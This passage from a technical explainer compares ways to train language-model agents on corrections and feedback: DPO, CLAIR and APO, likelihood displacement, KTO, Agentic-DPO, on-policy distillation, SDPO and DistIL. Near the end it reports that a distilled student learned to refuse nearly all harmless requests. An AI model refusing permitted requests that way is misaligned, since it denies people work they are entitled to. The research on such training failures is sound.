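A preference dataset normally requires two outputs and a judge to choose between them. Corrections don't need a separate judge because the critic's decision to change the action serves as the label. For example, at the turn where the student opened `format.py`, that action is the rejected output, and the critic's correction, opening `timezone.py`, is the preferred one. Training will lower the probability of the student's action even if it was just as good as the correction.

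Any words the two actions share before they first differ have the same probabilities in both, so they cancel out of the loss. For "open `format.py`" and "open `timezone.py`", the loss depends only on the file name and anything after it.

With the probabilities from the invoice example, DPO and SFT lead to quite different students. The SFT column below repeats the earlier calculation. For DPO, each step raises the logit of `timezone.py` by 1 and lowers that of `format.py` by 1:

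| Action | Before | After 5 SFT steps | After 5 DPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open `format.py` (the mistake) | 70.0% | 24.2% | 1.0% |
| Open `invoice.py` (also wrong) | 29.9% | 23.2% | 66.1% |
| Open `timezone.py` (the target) | 0.1% | 52.6% | 32.8% |

DPO almost eliminates the mistake, but the other wrong file, `invoice.py`, ends up with most of the probability. The pair contains no information about that file, so its logit doesn't change. SFT, by contrast, treats the corrected action as better than every alternative.

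### CLAIR and anchored losses

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested correction pairs on single answers in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. In their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), the student writes an answer and a stronger model revises it as little as possible. They told the stronger model to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needed no correction. In one example, the question included a table of five restaurants. The student wrote that two of them were in Paris, and the revision changed this to three while keeping the answer's outline and verdict. The revision also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so even a minimal revision can change the style of an answer as well as correct it.

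The reasoning behind CLAIR is that two answers can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality, and DPO will exploit any difference that lowers the loss. To test this, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. The student was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4-turbo was both reviser and judge. The last column gives the share of distinct tokens that the two answers have in common:

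| Dataset | Rejected answer | Preferred answer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | The student's | GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | 43% |
| On-policy judge | The student's | A better one by the student | 39% |
| Off-policy judge | Another model's | A better one by another model | 18% |
| Stronger Preferred | The student's | A new one by GPT-4-turbo | 24% |

A pair shows which answer is better, but not whether the better one is good enough to copy. If a student usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, raising the probability of an 8 because it beat a 6 would make the student worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore designed Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a family of losses that fix the direction in which each answer should move. They tested two:

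$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r^+) + \sigma(\hat r^-), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\hat r^+) - \sigma(\hat r^+ - \hat r^-),$$

where $\hat r^+$ and $\hat r^-$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. APO-zero raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, and the rejected one more. It is meant for students that are already better than the preferred answers.

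DPO and APO-zero both push the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. DPO always gives the two pushes equal weight, while APO-zero weights each by $\sigma(\hat r)(1-\sigma(\hat r))$, which is largest when the answer's probability has hardly changed. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, if the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 30 and the preferred answer's by 1, APO-zero pushes the preferred answer up about 5.5 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down.

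The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained for 18 epochs, saved the student after each one, and tested every checkpoint on two versions of the benchmark. The table shows the best checkpoint's gain in points on the June version, then on the August version:

| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 |
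| On-policy judge | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 |
| Off-policy judge | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

CLAIR with APO-zero raised the student's June score by 7.65 points, from 41.45% to 49.10%, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. This figure overstates the improvement because it comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by its score on the same test. The average gain over the run was 2.93 points. Over half of the best checkpoint's net gain came from trivia questions, while its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

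The averages are a better guide to whether revisions helped. With the most favourable loss for each dataset, CLAIR's average gain was a modest 1.33 points higher than the on-policy judge's on both the June and August versions. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges the answers, the on-policy judge's pairs did better, with a gain of 7.63 points against 5.08 for CLAIR with APO-zero.

GPT-4-turbo also wrote the preferred answers in Stronger Preferred, but from scratch instead of by revising the student's answers. Training on pairs helped only with the revised answers. On Stronger Preferred, DPO and APO-zero both lowered the score, and plain SFT on the preferred answers worked best, gaining 2.45 points on the June version and 5.05 on the August version. SFT may therefore be the better choice when the critic rewrites answers entirely.

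### When the preferred output loses probability

The DPO loss allows the preferred output to become less likely during training, and this often happens in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It does little harm if the lost probability goes to outputs that are just as good, but it can also go to outputs that mean the opposite of the preferred one.

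If every action had its own logit, as in the invoice example, each DPO step would make the preferred action more likely. In a language model, the logits come from shared internal representations, so a step can make the preferred action less likely. Suppose a model places three answers on a line from negative to positive, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. One step of training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state one unit in the positive direction, which changes the logits by −2, −1 and +1. "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. If "No" starts at 90% and the others at 5% each, two such steps leave "No" at 25% and "Yes" at 75%.

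Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained three models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on a single prompt and one pair of one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and that of "Yes" rose sharply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" gained the most probability. The effect can occur without limited model capacity or the interaction of many training examples, the causes proposed in earlier explanations.

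They then used DPO to train two chat models solely to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and refusals counted as better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training lowered the probability of refusals in general, and some of that probability shifted to compliance.

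### Can small revisions and DPO be reconciled?

These findings seem to count against CLAIR, which deliberately makes the two outputs in each pair similar. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues (2024) had suggested that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, where few changes turn one output into the other. If so, a minimal revision would be close to the worst kind of training pair.

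Edit distance turned out to be a poor predictor. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a dataset by similarity, took groups of 512 at different points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. When they ranked by edit distance, the preferred outputs gained probability in almost every group. They then ranked by a measure of their own, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

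$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2.$$

Here $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal representations over the tokens of the preferred and rejected outputs. Ranking the groups by score now exactly matched ranking them by displacement, and the groups with the highest scores lost the most probability. Two refusals can share few words and still have similar representations, while a correction that changes one number may have a quite different representation from the original.

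CLAIR's pairs are also less alike than the word "minimal" suggests. On average, a revision differs from the original by 1,108 character edits, compared with 1,258 between the two answers in an on-policy judge pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured only this kind of textual similarity, so it is unknown whether CLAIR pairs have low CHES scores.

The choice of loss explains more. CLAIR's largest gain came with APO-zero, which directly raises the probability of preferred answers. With DPO on the same pairs, the best June gain was only 0.55 points. On all four datasets, DPO at first behaved like APO-zero on held-out pairs, then drifted towards the low implicit rewards of APO-down. This is the wrong direction for CLAIR, since APO-down made the student worse on both versions of the test. But APO-down gave the best results for the off-policy pairs, where weaker models had written about 80% of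 the preferred answers. Lowering the probability of a preferred output is therefore harmful when that output is better than whatever replaces it. However, the student still gained 5.05 points on the August version from DPO on CLAIR pairs, so this drop in probability does not always ruin the result.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected answers in a 1.4B model trained on pairs from one source. In a 7B model trained on pairs from models of different strengths, DPO raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones. They attribute the second result to clearer differences within the pairs, combined with enough model capacity.

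The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, but corrected agent actions may be more likely than CLAIR's long answers to lose probability during training. `open format.py` and `open timezone.py` are short commands of the same form, which makes them more like "No" and "Never". A trainer can check for this by tracking the log-probability of the corrected actions as well as the loss. If the log-probability falls, adding an SFT term on the preferred action helps. In the refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop, although keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more than adding the term did.

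### LEAP's comparison of SFT, KTO and DPO

Choudhury and Sodhi compared three updates on LEAP's corrections. Each student trained for one round and then played ALFWorld:

| Update | Familiar games | Unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 65.7% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 74.3% | 71.6% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 74.3% | 70.9% |
| KTO, student's actions given zero weight | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| SFT | 96.4% | 91.0% |

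Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization for outputs that someone has labelled good or bad, without pairing them. The name refers to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO maximises a value $v$ for each output:

$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\ell - z_0)\big) & \text{if the output is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \ell)\big) & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases} \qquad \ell = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

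The reference point $z_0$ estimates the KL divergence between the student and the reference policy, so a good output's log-probability, relative to the reference policy, has to rise by more than this estimate. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are normally both 1. A correction gives KTO one good example and one bad one. KTO could also use the turns that a critic left unchanged as good examples, but DPO can't use them because they don't contain a pair.

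Choudhury and Sodhi set $\lambda_U$ to zero, which removes the student's own actions from training and leaves SFT on the corrected actions, with a weight that shrinks as those actions become more likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 18% of its initial value when $\ell$ exceeds $z_0$ by 30. The table therefore compares SFT, a damped form of SFT, and DPO, but does not test KTO's use of bad examples. On the 134 unfamiliar games, SFT and the damped form differed by only four wins.

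DPO's shortfall is much larger, at 26 wins out of 134. Choudhury and Sodhi suggest that SFT uses the corrections more aggressively, because it treats the corrected action as better than any alternative. This difference is visible in the invoice example, where DPO left `invoice.py` untouched. The wording of the pairs may also have contributed. GPT-4o rewrote the student's reasons as well as its actions, so the two responses in a pair could differ in style as much as in the decision. Stronger Preferred had the same weakness, and SFT did best there too.

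The comparison covers one game, one 8B student and one round of training. SFT also had more data, because LEAP's SFT update pools the corrections with earlier demonstrations, while its DPO update uses only the latest pairs. The learning rate could matter too, since Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's results depended on it more than on any other setting, and that KTO's best learning rate was usually 2 to 10 times DPO's.

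The methods rank differently in other experiments. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7B chat model on general preference data, it scored 53.5% on a mathematics test with KTO, 40.0% with DPO and 39.0% with SFT. They conclude that no single loss is best everywhere. On CLAIR's pairs, the best August gains were 5.80 points with KTO, 5.05 with DPO and 2.70 with SFT. LEAP's result is good evidence for trying SFT first when a well-informed teacher corrects an agent that has much to learn, but it does not establish a general ranking.

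### Agentic-DPO

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, use pairs to get more out of expert rollouts. Unlike LEAP, which works on the student's states, Agentic-DPO collects the student's mistakes in the expert's states:

1. Fine-tune the student on the expert rollouts, and keep a frozen copy as the reference policy.
2. At each expert state, sample four actions from the current student without carrying them out.
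3. Discard actions that are malformed or amount to the same decision as the expert's.
4. Take the remaining action that the student considers most likely as the rejected one, and the expert's as the preferred one.
5. Train on these pairs with a DPO loss plus an SFT term on the expert's action, then return to step 2 with the updated student.

Step 3 matters because two commands can look different and do the same thing. To separate the decision further from its wording, Chen and Yuille show the same pair in several formats, with tools renamed or calls written in another syntax. They tested the method on tool use (StableToolBench), customer service in a simulated shop (τ-bench retail) and web pages (Mind2Web), with Qwen3.5 students:

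| Training | StableToolBench, 2B | τ-bench retail, 9B | Mind2Web, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1% | 21.7% | 45.6% |
| SFT with varied formats | 83.4% | 23.8% | 52.4% |
| DPO on whole rollouts | 85.3% | 20.9% | 56.8% |
| GRPO | 85.0% | 40.0% | not run |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9% | 41.4% | 64.4% |

Varied formats alone gave much of the gain on StableToolBench. They added 26.3 points to SFT, compared with 30.9 for preferences alone and 33.8 for both together. On τ-bench, the formats added only 2.1 points and the preferences added another 17.6. DPO on whole rollouts was very unstable there, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points between runs. A pair of long rollouts involves many decisions, whereas Agentic-DPO compares two actions in the same state.

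Agentic-DPO and GRPO performed about equally well on τ-bench, given the variation between runs. But an Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long because the student had to complete new conversations.

The SFT term was essential during preference training. Without it, the 2B student scored 72.5% on StableToolBench, lower than when it was trained with varied formats and no preferences. Chen and Yuille included the term to stop the expert action from losing probability, and the lower score is consistent with such displacement. Without the initial SFT stage, the student scored zero because its actions no longer followed the required syntax.

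In Chen and Yuille's simplified analysis, the SFT and preference terms initially push in the same direction, with strengths $\lambda$ and $\beta/2$. At their settings of $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.008$, SFT would supply more than 99% of the first update. Real actions span many tokens, so the balance may differ in practice. Still, the method is probably closer to SFT with an added contrast than to the plain DPO that did poorly in LEAP, so the two results conflict less than their headline numbers suggest.

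Every pair starts from an expert state, so covariate shift remains. Chen and Yuille therefore recommend the method for tasks where the expert rollouts cover the important decisions.

### Fresh pairs and fixed pairs

A rejected action is more useful while the student still takes it. After five DPO steps in the invoice example, the student opens `format.py` 1% of the time, `invoice.py` 66% and `timezone.py` 33%. Two more steps on the original pair, which has `format.py` as the rejected action, raise the probability of opening `timezone.py` to 79%. If the trainer instead samples the student again, it will probably get `invoice.py`, and two steps on a pair with `invoice.py` as the rejected action raise that probability to 96%.

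Tajwar and colleagues studied how much fresh samples help in general. In one set of tests, they trained language models on artificial preferences about answer length. Training on samples from the current student gave better results than training on older ones when the starting model rarely wrote answers of the preferred length, but made little difference when it already wrote answers of about that length. A reward model trained on the original pairs scored the new samples, so no new preference labels were needed.

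Lowering the probability of rejected answers helped under the same conditions. DPO beat SFT on the preferred answers when the best answers were unlikely at the start, and the two were about equal when the best answers were already common. Tajwar and colleagues see the second case in an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that SFT on a strong teacher's answers can match AI feedback. Combining fresh samples with lowering the probability of rejected answers also worked well. On the tasks with rare target lengths, DPO on fresh pairs learned faster and reached better results than DPO on fixed pairs, and it also beat PPO.

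The student wrote both answers in those fresh pairs, so the experiments do not test corrections directly. Such pairs can also be too similar. In the refusal experiment, most pairs of the model's own answers contained two refusals. A correction avoids this problem if the critic supplies an action the student would not have chosen. It also suits tasks whose best outputs are rare, where Tajwar and colleagues found the largest benefits.

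The newer Agentic-DPO replaces its rejected actions at the start of every round. On StableToolBench, the 2B student improved over several rounds and then began to overfit. The 4B student improved more slowly, and the 9B student reached its best score after one round. Larger students may need fewer replacements because their first mistakes are already nearly correct. However, each round also adds training steps, so these results do not separate the effect of new mistakes from that of longer training.

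Refreshing a correction pair can take little compute, because the trainer can reuse the critic's action and sample only a new one from the student. The trainer has to call the critic again when the student starts to reach states that no stored correction covers.

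## Corrections at every token

A corrected demonstration or a correction pair deals with one decision at a time. A teacher whose token probabilities are available can grade every token the student writes, without writing a correction itself. This is on-policy distillation, and Thinking Machines Lab implements it with a small change to an ordinary reinforcement learning loop:

1. The student writes an attempt, and the trainer records the probability the student gave to each token it chose.
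2. The teacher processes the same text once and returns its own probability for each of those tokens.
3. The trainer subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's at every position.
4. The differences take the place of the advantages in a policy-gradient update, and the updated student writes the next attempt.

The loop minimises the reverse KL divergence from the teacher $\pi_T$, summed over the states $s_t$ in the student's own text:

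$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big], \qquad A_t = \log\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

The advantage $A_t$ is positive if the teacher gives the chosen token $y_t$ a higher probability than the student did, and negative if it gives a lower one. Its expected value under the student's distribution is the negative of the reverse KL at that position.

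Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because the cubes melt. A 4B student treated the question as arithmetic. A 235B teacher gave the largest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. The final answer was wrong but received no penalty, because it followed predictably from the preceding text. GRPO would have penalised every token in the attempt equally.

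Each token has its own grade, so the trainer can also use unfinished attempts.

### Naming the better token

The student in the invoice example starts from the same probabilities as before, with 70% on `format.py`. Suppose the teacher gives 2% to `format.py`, 8% to `invoice.py` and 90% to `timezone.py`, the right file. If the student writes `format`, the advantage is $\log(0.02/0.70) = -3.56$. If it wrote `timezone`, the advantage would be $+6.80$, but that happens once in a thousand attempts. The table shows how three kinds of update change the student, with steps of size 1 on the logits:

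| Update | `format.py` | `invoice.py` | `timezone.py` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.10% |
| Chosen token only, one step after writing `format` | 21.8% | 78.2% | 0.09% |
| All tokens, reverse KL, five steps | 22.5% | 77.4% | 0.10% |
| All tokens, forward KL, five steps | 29.2% | 32.0% | 38.9% |

Scoring only the chosen token makes the mistake less likely but shifts the student towards the other wrong file. Song and Zheng explain that a negative score raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to the student's current probabilities. The logit of a token the student almost never writes therefore barely rises, even if the teacher gives that token a high probability.

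Comparing the full distributions includes `timezone` in every update, but it takes a lot of compute when the vocabulary is large. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common compromise, which is to compare only the student's $k$ most likely tokens and rescale both models' probabilities for those tokens to add up to one. With $k = 2$ in the invoice example, this excludes `timezone`. The rescaled teacher then gives `invoice.py` a probability of 80%, and the student learns to open the wrong file. Using the teacher's most likely tokens instead would keep the right file in the comparison.

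In practice, a short list of tokens is often enough. In successful runs, Li and colleagues found that the tokens on both models' top-$k$ lists held 97 to 99% of the probability, and that training on those tokens alone matched training on the whole top-$k$ list. This supports using a short list when the two models already largely agree, but less so when the student would hardly ever produce the correction.

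The third row of the table shows that a full comparison can fail too. Reverse KL multiplies the update to each logit by the student's own probability for that token, so `timezone` barely moves even though the calculation includes the teacher's 90%. Forward KL's update is just the teacher's probability minus the student's. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) prove in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* that reverse KL can be much slower as a result. For a student whose logits can be adjusted directly, the time forward KL needs to raise a token's probability from a small initial value $p$ grows with the logarithm of $1/p$. For reverse KL, it grows roughly as a power of $1/p$.

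The test used 96 Python functions first released after the student, a 1.5B model. The teacher was an 8B model with extra training on those functions. With forward KL, the student quickly learned to name the right function as often as the teacher did. With reverse KL, it learned much more slowly, even though both versions compared the full vocabulary. An equal mixture of the two divergences did about as well as forward KL.

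But when Strauss and colleagues trained small students on mathematics the students could already partly do, reverse KL matched or beat forward KL, and its advantage grew with the size of the teacher. They explain that forward KL pushes a small student to copy reasoning it cannot carry out, while reverse KL favours good solutions it can already produce. For corrections, this suggests using forward KL, or a mixture of the two, when the teacher's output contains something new to the student.

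### Savings in compute, and use in large models

The best-known evidence for on-policy distillation comes from the technical report for Qwen3 (2025), a family of open models. Its developers began with a student that had already trained on text from larger models, then compared two ways of continuing:

| Training | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting student | Not reported | 55.0% | 55.6% |
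| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |

AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions. Distillation gave better scores on both with a tenth of the computing time. However, the 1,800 hours do not include the computing time used to train the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment with an 8B student that had reached 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 examples. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised it to 70%. Extrapolating from the SFT results, the company estimated that SFT would have needed about two million examples to reach 70%. On that estimate, distillation used 9 times less compute if the SFT examples already existed, and about 30 times less if the teacher still had to generate them.

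In a second, more direct comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy caught up with the teacher in fewer than 10 steps and used 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning run. The company describes distillation as a shortcut to a strategy that reinforcement learning has already found. The saving is available only to those who already have a teacher, and training the one in this experiment took the full reinforcement learning run.

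Several developers of large models now use the method. Li and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, and Strauss and colleagues cite Kimi K3 as one of the models whose developers use it to merge several specialised models into one. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the labs all justify the method on the grounds that the teacher gives more detailed feedback. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes adding the method to an open training framework and reports a test on a single eight-GPU machine, in which a 35B student learned to reason more briefly, as its teacher did, without losing performance.

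A higher-scoring teacher does not guarantee a better student. Li and colleagues took a 1.5B model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it towards its earlier version. As expected, it lost all its gains. When they instead used a 7B teacher from the same family as the earlier version, the student fell to the same level, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student. On the student's text, the 7B model's token probabilities were evidently much like those of the earlier version. Teachers that had gone through further reinforcement learning helped much more than teachers from the student's own training pipeline. Li and colleagues also found that the teacher's grades become less reliable later in a long attempt, which is a concern for agents.

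### SDPO: the student rereads its attempt

A developer training its strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which instead uses a self-teacher, the student model itself with feedback added to its prompt.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to `n`. The model's function returns `range(1, n + 1)` as a list, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The trainer then adds the feedback to the same model's context and recomputes the probability of each token in the original answer. Most of the probabilities hardly change, but they shift at the end of the range, where the answer has to be different, so training changes the student mainly there. This process uses neither a supplied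 solution nor a second answer from the model.

For each question, SDPO works as follows:

1. The student writes a group of attempts, as in GRPO.
2. The environment checks them and returns its output, such as an error message or a failed test.
3. The trainer builds the self-teacher's prompt from the question, a correct attempt from the same group if there is one, and the output from the failed attempt.
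4. The self-teacher reads the original attempt as if it were its own answer and gives its probabilities at every position.
5. The student, which sees only the question, moves towards those probabilities.

With $x$ for the question and $f$ for the feedback, the advantage of a possible token $v$ is

$$A_t(v) = \log\pi_\theta(v\mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log\pi_\theta(v\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

SDPO computes this for the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position and groups the rest together. Scoring a finished attempt is much faster than generating one, so a training step takes only slightly longer than in GRPO.

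The student and teacher share their parameters, which can make training unstable. When the teacher was the current student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. A teacher frozen at the start of training gave 48.8%, and one updated slowly towards the student gave 49.3 to 50.6%. Hübotter and colleagues also replaced reverse KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two.

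### Results against GRPO

The main test used 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. An 8B Qwen3 student started at 27.9% and reached 48.8% with SDPO, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

Part of this gain came from the feedback and part from grading tokens separately. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages into a single number per attempt, the student still beat GRPO, and separate advantages for each token added more. They also varied the contents of the self-teacher's prompt, here with 60 training steps:

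| Added to the prompt | Self-teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Environment output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct attempt from the group | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the student's failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Adding the output to a correct attempt hardly improved the self-teacher's own answers, but it raised the student's score by 5.7 points. A teacher's test score therefore doesn't fully measure how well it can teach. Showing the self-teacher the failed attempt made things worse, because it tended to repeat that attempt.

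SDPO can also work where the environment returns only right or wrong, by using correct attempts as feedback for failed ones. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2% across two students, against 66.6% for GRPO. GRPO did better on biology with both students, and on tool use with one. In this setting, when every attempt in a group fails, the self-teacher has no useful extra information, much as GRPO has no gradient.

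Error messages remove that limitation. Hübotter and colleagues took nine problems that the 8B model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 tries, and trained a separate copy on each. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. The self-teacher could rarely solve these problems itself at the start, so it helped by making many small corrections to failed attempts.

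The method depends on how well the model can use feedback in its prompt. SDPO beat GRPO by a large margin with Qwen3-8B and by a slight one with the smallest Qwen3 models, but it did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues add that misleading feedback could leave the student with nothing to learn.

### KernelBench, where feedback did not help

A larger model does not guarantee that feedback will help either. Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, applied SDPO to a 120B model on KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics chips. The self-teacher's prompt included whether the program compiled, whether it was correct, how fast it ran and any errors. The score is the share of programs that were both correct and faster than a reference version:

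| Self-teacher's prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With execution feedback | 35.6% | 18.8% | 24.4% | 26.3% |
| Without it | 38.8% | 23.8% | 28.8% | 30.4% |

Scores varied much more between runs than between the two methods, but feedback gave the lower score in all three runs. Barnes suggests that detailed feedback is redundant when the environment already measures speed on a continuous scale, and that a model this large may already be able to interpret the errors. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the method. SDPO's advantages replace the reward, so the version without feedback was not learning from the speed measurements either.

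The set-up may explain more. Barnes made only a few updates, on five tasks. The model had already trained on similar tasks and wrote correct programs 98.4% of the time. The self-teacher also scored only the tokens the student had chosen, so its scores could not directly identify a faster alternative. GRPO did no better under similar conditions, at 30.6%. The result shows that execution feedback does not always help, but it is weak evidence against SDPO on problems the model usually fails.

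### Written feedback from a judge

The feedback can also come from a critic model. In *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Moeini, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the critic reads the student's attempt and writes a critique. The teacher then rereads the attempt with the critique in its prompt and grades each token. The critic can be any model that writes text because, unlike the teacher in ordinary distillation, it doesn't need to reveal its token probabilities or share the student's vocabulary.

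Moeini and colleagues identify two problems with this arrangement. The first is that the student also picks up the teacher's phrasing and formatting habits, which have nothing to do with the critique. They therefore compare the teacher's probabilities with and without the critique, and train the student on the difference.

Measuring that change by the difference in log-probability can favour the wrong token. If the critique raises the probability of the right token from 95% to 98% and that of a wrong one from 1% to 1.2%, the difference is 0.03 for the right token and 0.18 for the wrong one. Moeini and colleagues instead divide each increase in probability by the distance that was left to 100%, which gives 0.6 for the right token and 0.002 for the wrong one.

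The second problem is that much of the advice goes unused. A critique may recommend a different approach, but the teacher can only grade the text the student wrote, and the advice may no longer apply once the student has taken another path. Moeini and colleagues therefore also train on attempts the teacher writes after reading the critique. Their method beat SDPO on trivia, science, tool use and simulated household tasks. A corrected action has the same advantage over token grades because it can show the student a step that its own attempt never reached.

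### When a better teacher makes the student worse

SDPO assumes that moving towards a better teacher improves the student. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this can fail with both reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They describe a choice between an excellent, a mediocre and a bad action. The numbers below are an illustration of their argument:

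| | Excellent (reward 1) | Mediocre (reward 0.5) | Bad (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5% | 65% | 30% | 0.375 |
| Teacher | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.525 |
| Student after a reverse KL step | 7.2% | 57.3% | 35.6% | 0.358 |
| Student after a Jensen–Shannon step | 5.5% | 63.8% | 30.7% | 0.374 |
| Student after a forward cross-entropy step | 9.5% | 59.0% | 31.5% | 0.390 |

Each row shows one natural-gradient step of size 0.1, an idealised update that acts directly on the probabilities, whatever parameters produce them. The teacher is better overall, but it rarely takes the mediocre action. That disagreement has a large effect on the reverse KL step, which takes 7.7 points away from the mediocre action. Most of them go to the bad action, which starts with much more probability than the excellent one.

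Forward cross-entropy is the SFT loss averaged over the teacher's possible actions, and at a given state it is equivalent to forward KL. Its step moves every probability a tenth of the way to the teacher's, so the reward also moves a tenth of the way to the teacher's, from 0.375 to 0.390.

In this small example, repeated reverse KL steps would eventually bring the student to the teacher, so the drop in reward would be temporary. The drop matters more if training stops early or if the teacher changes along with the student, as it does in SDPO. The guarantee for forward cross-entropy covers only small steps over a fixed set of states. It also requires that the student be able to move in the teacher's direction, which it can't do when the teacher walks straight to a hidden mug.

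Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, uses the DAgger loop, with the teacher's whole distribution over actions as the label in each state the student reaches. Forward cross-entropy can also be estimated from actions sampled from the teacher, so the teacher can be a person or a model whose probabilities are unavailable.

DistIL also changes how earlier tokens get credit. SDPO reduces the disagreement between the two models at each token separately, even if an earlier token led to that disagreement. DistIL adds a term that makes a token less likely if it led to states where the models disagree. In a two-step example, Agrawal and colleagues prove that training without this term can settle at a reward of 1/3 when 2/5 is possible.

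Other evidence on looking ahead is less favourable. Thinking Machines Lab tried it and found no improvement. Strauss and colleagues show that a reverse KL objective over whole answers favours tokens after which the student and teacher easily agree, even when the teacher would rarely choose those tokens. In one experiment the teacher refused 17.5% of harmless requests, but the student learned to refuse nearly all of them, because refusals are short and formulaic and the two models agree on how they continue. Grading each token separately avoided this. DistIL's objective is different, but its extra term could also favour predictable continuations.

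In practice DistIL did somewhat better than SDPO:

| Test | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Science questions, Olmo3-7B | 62.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |

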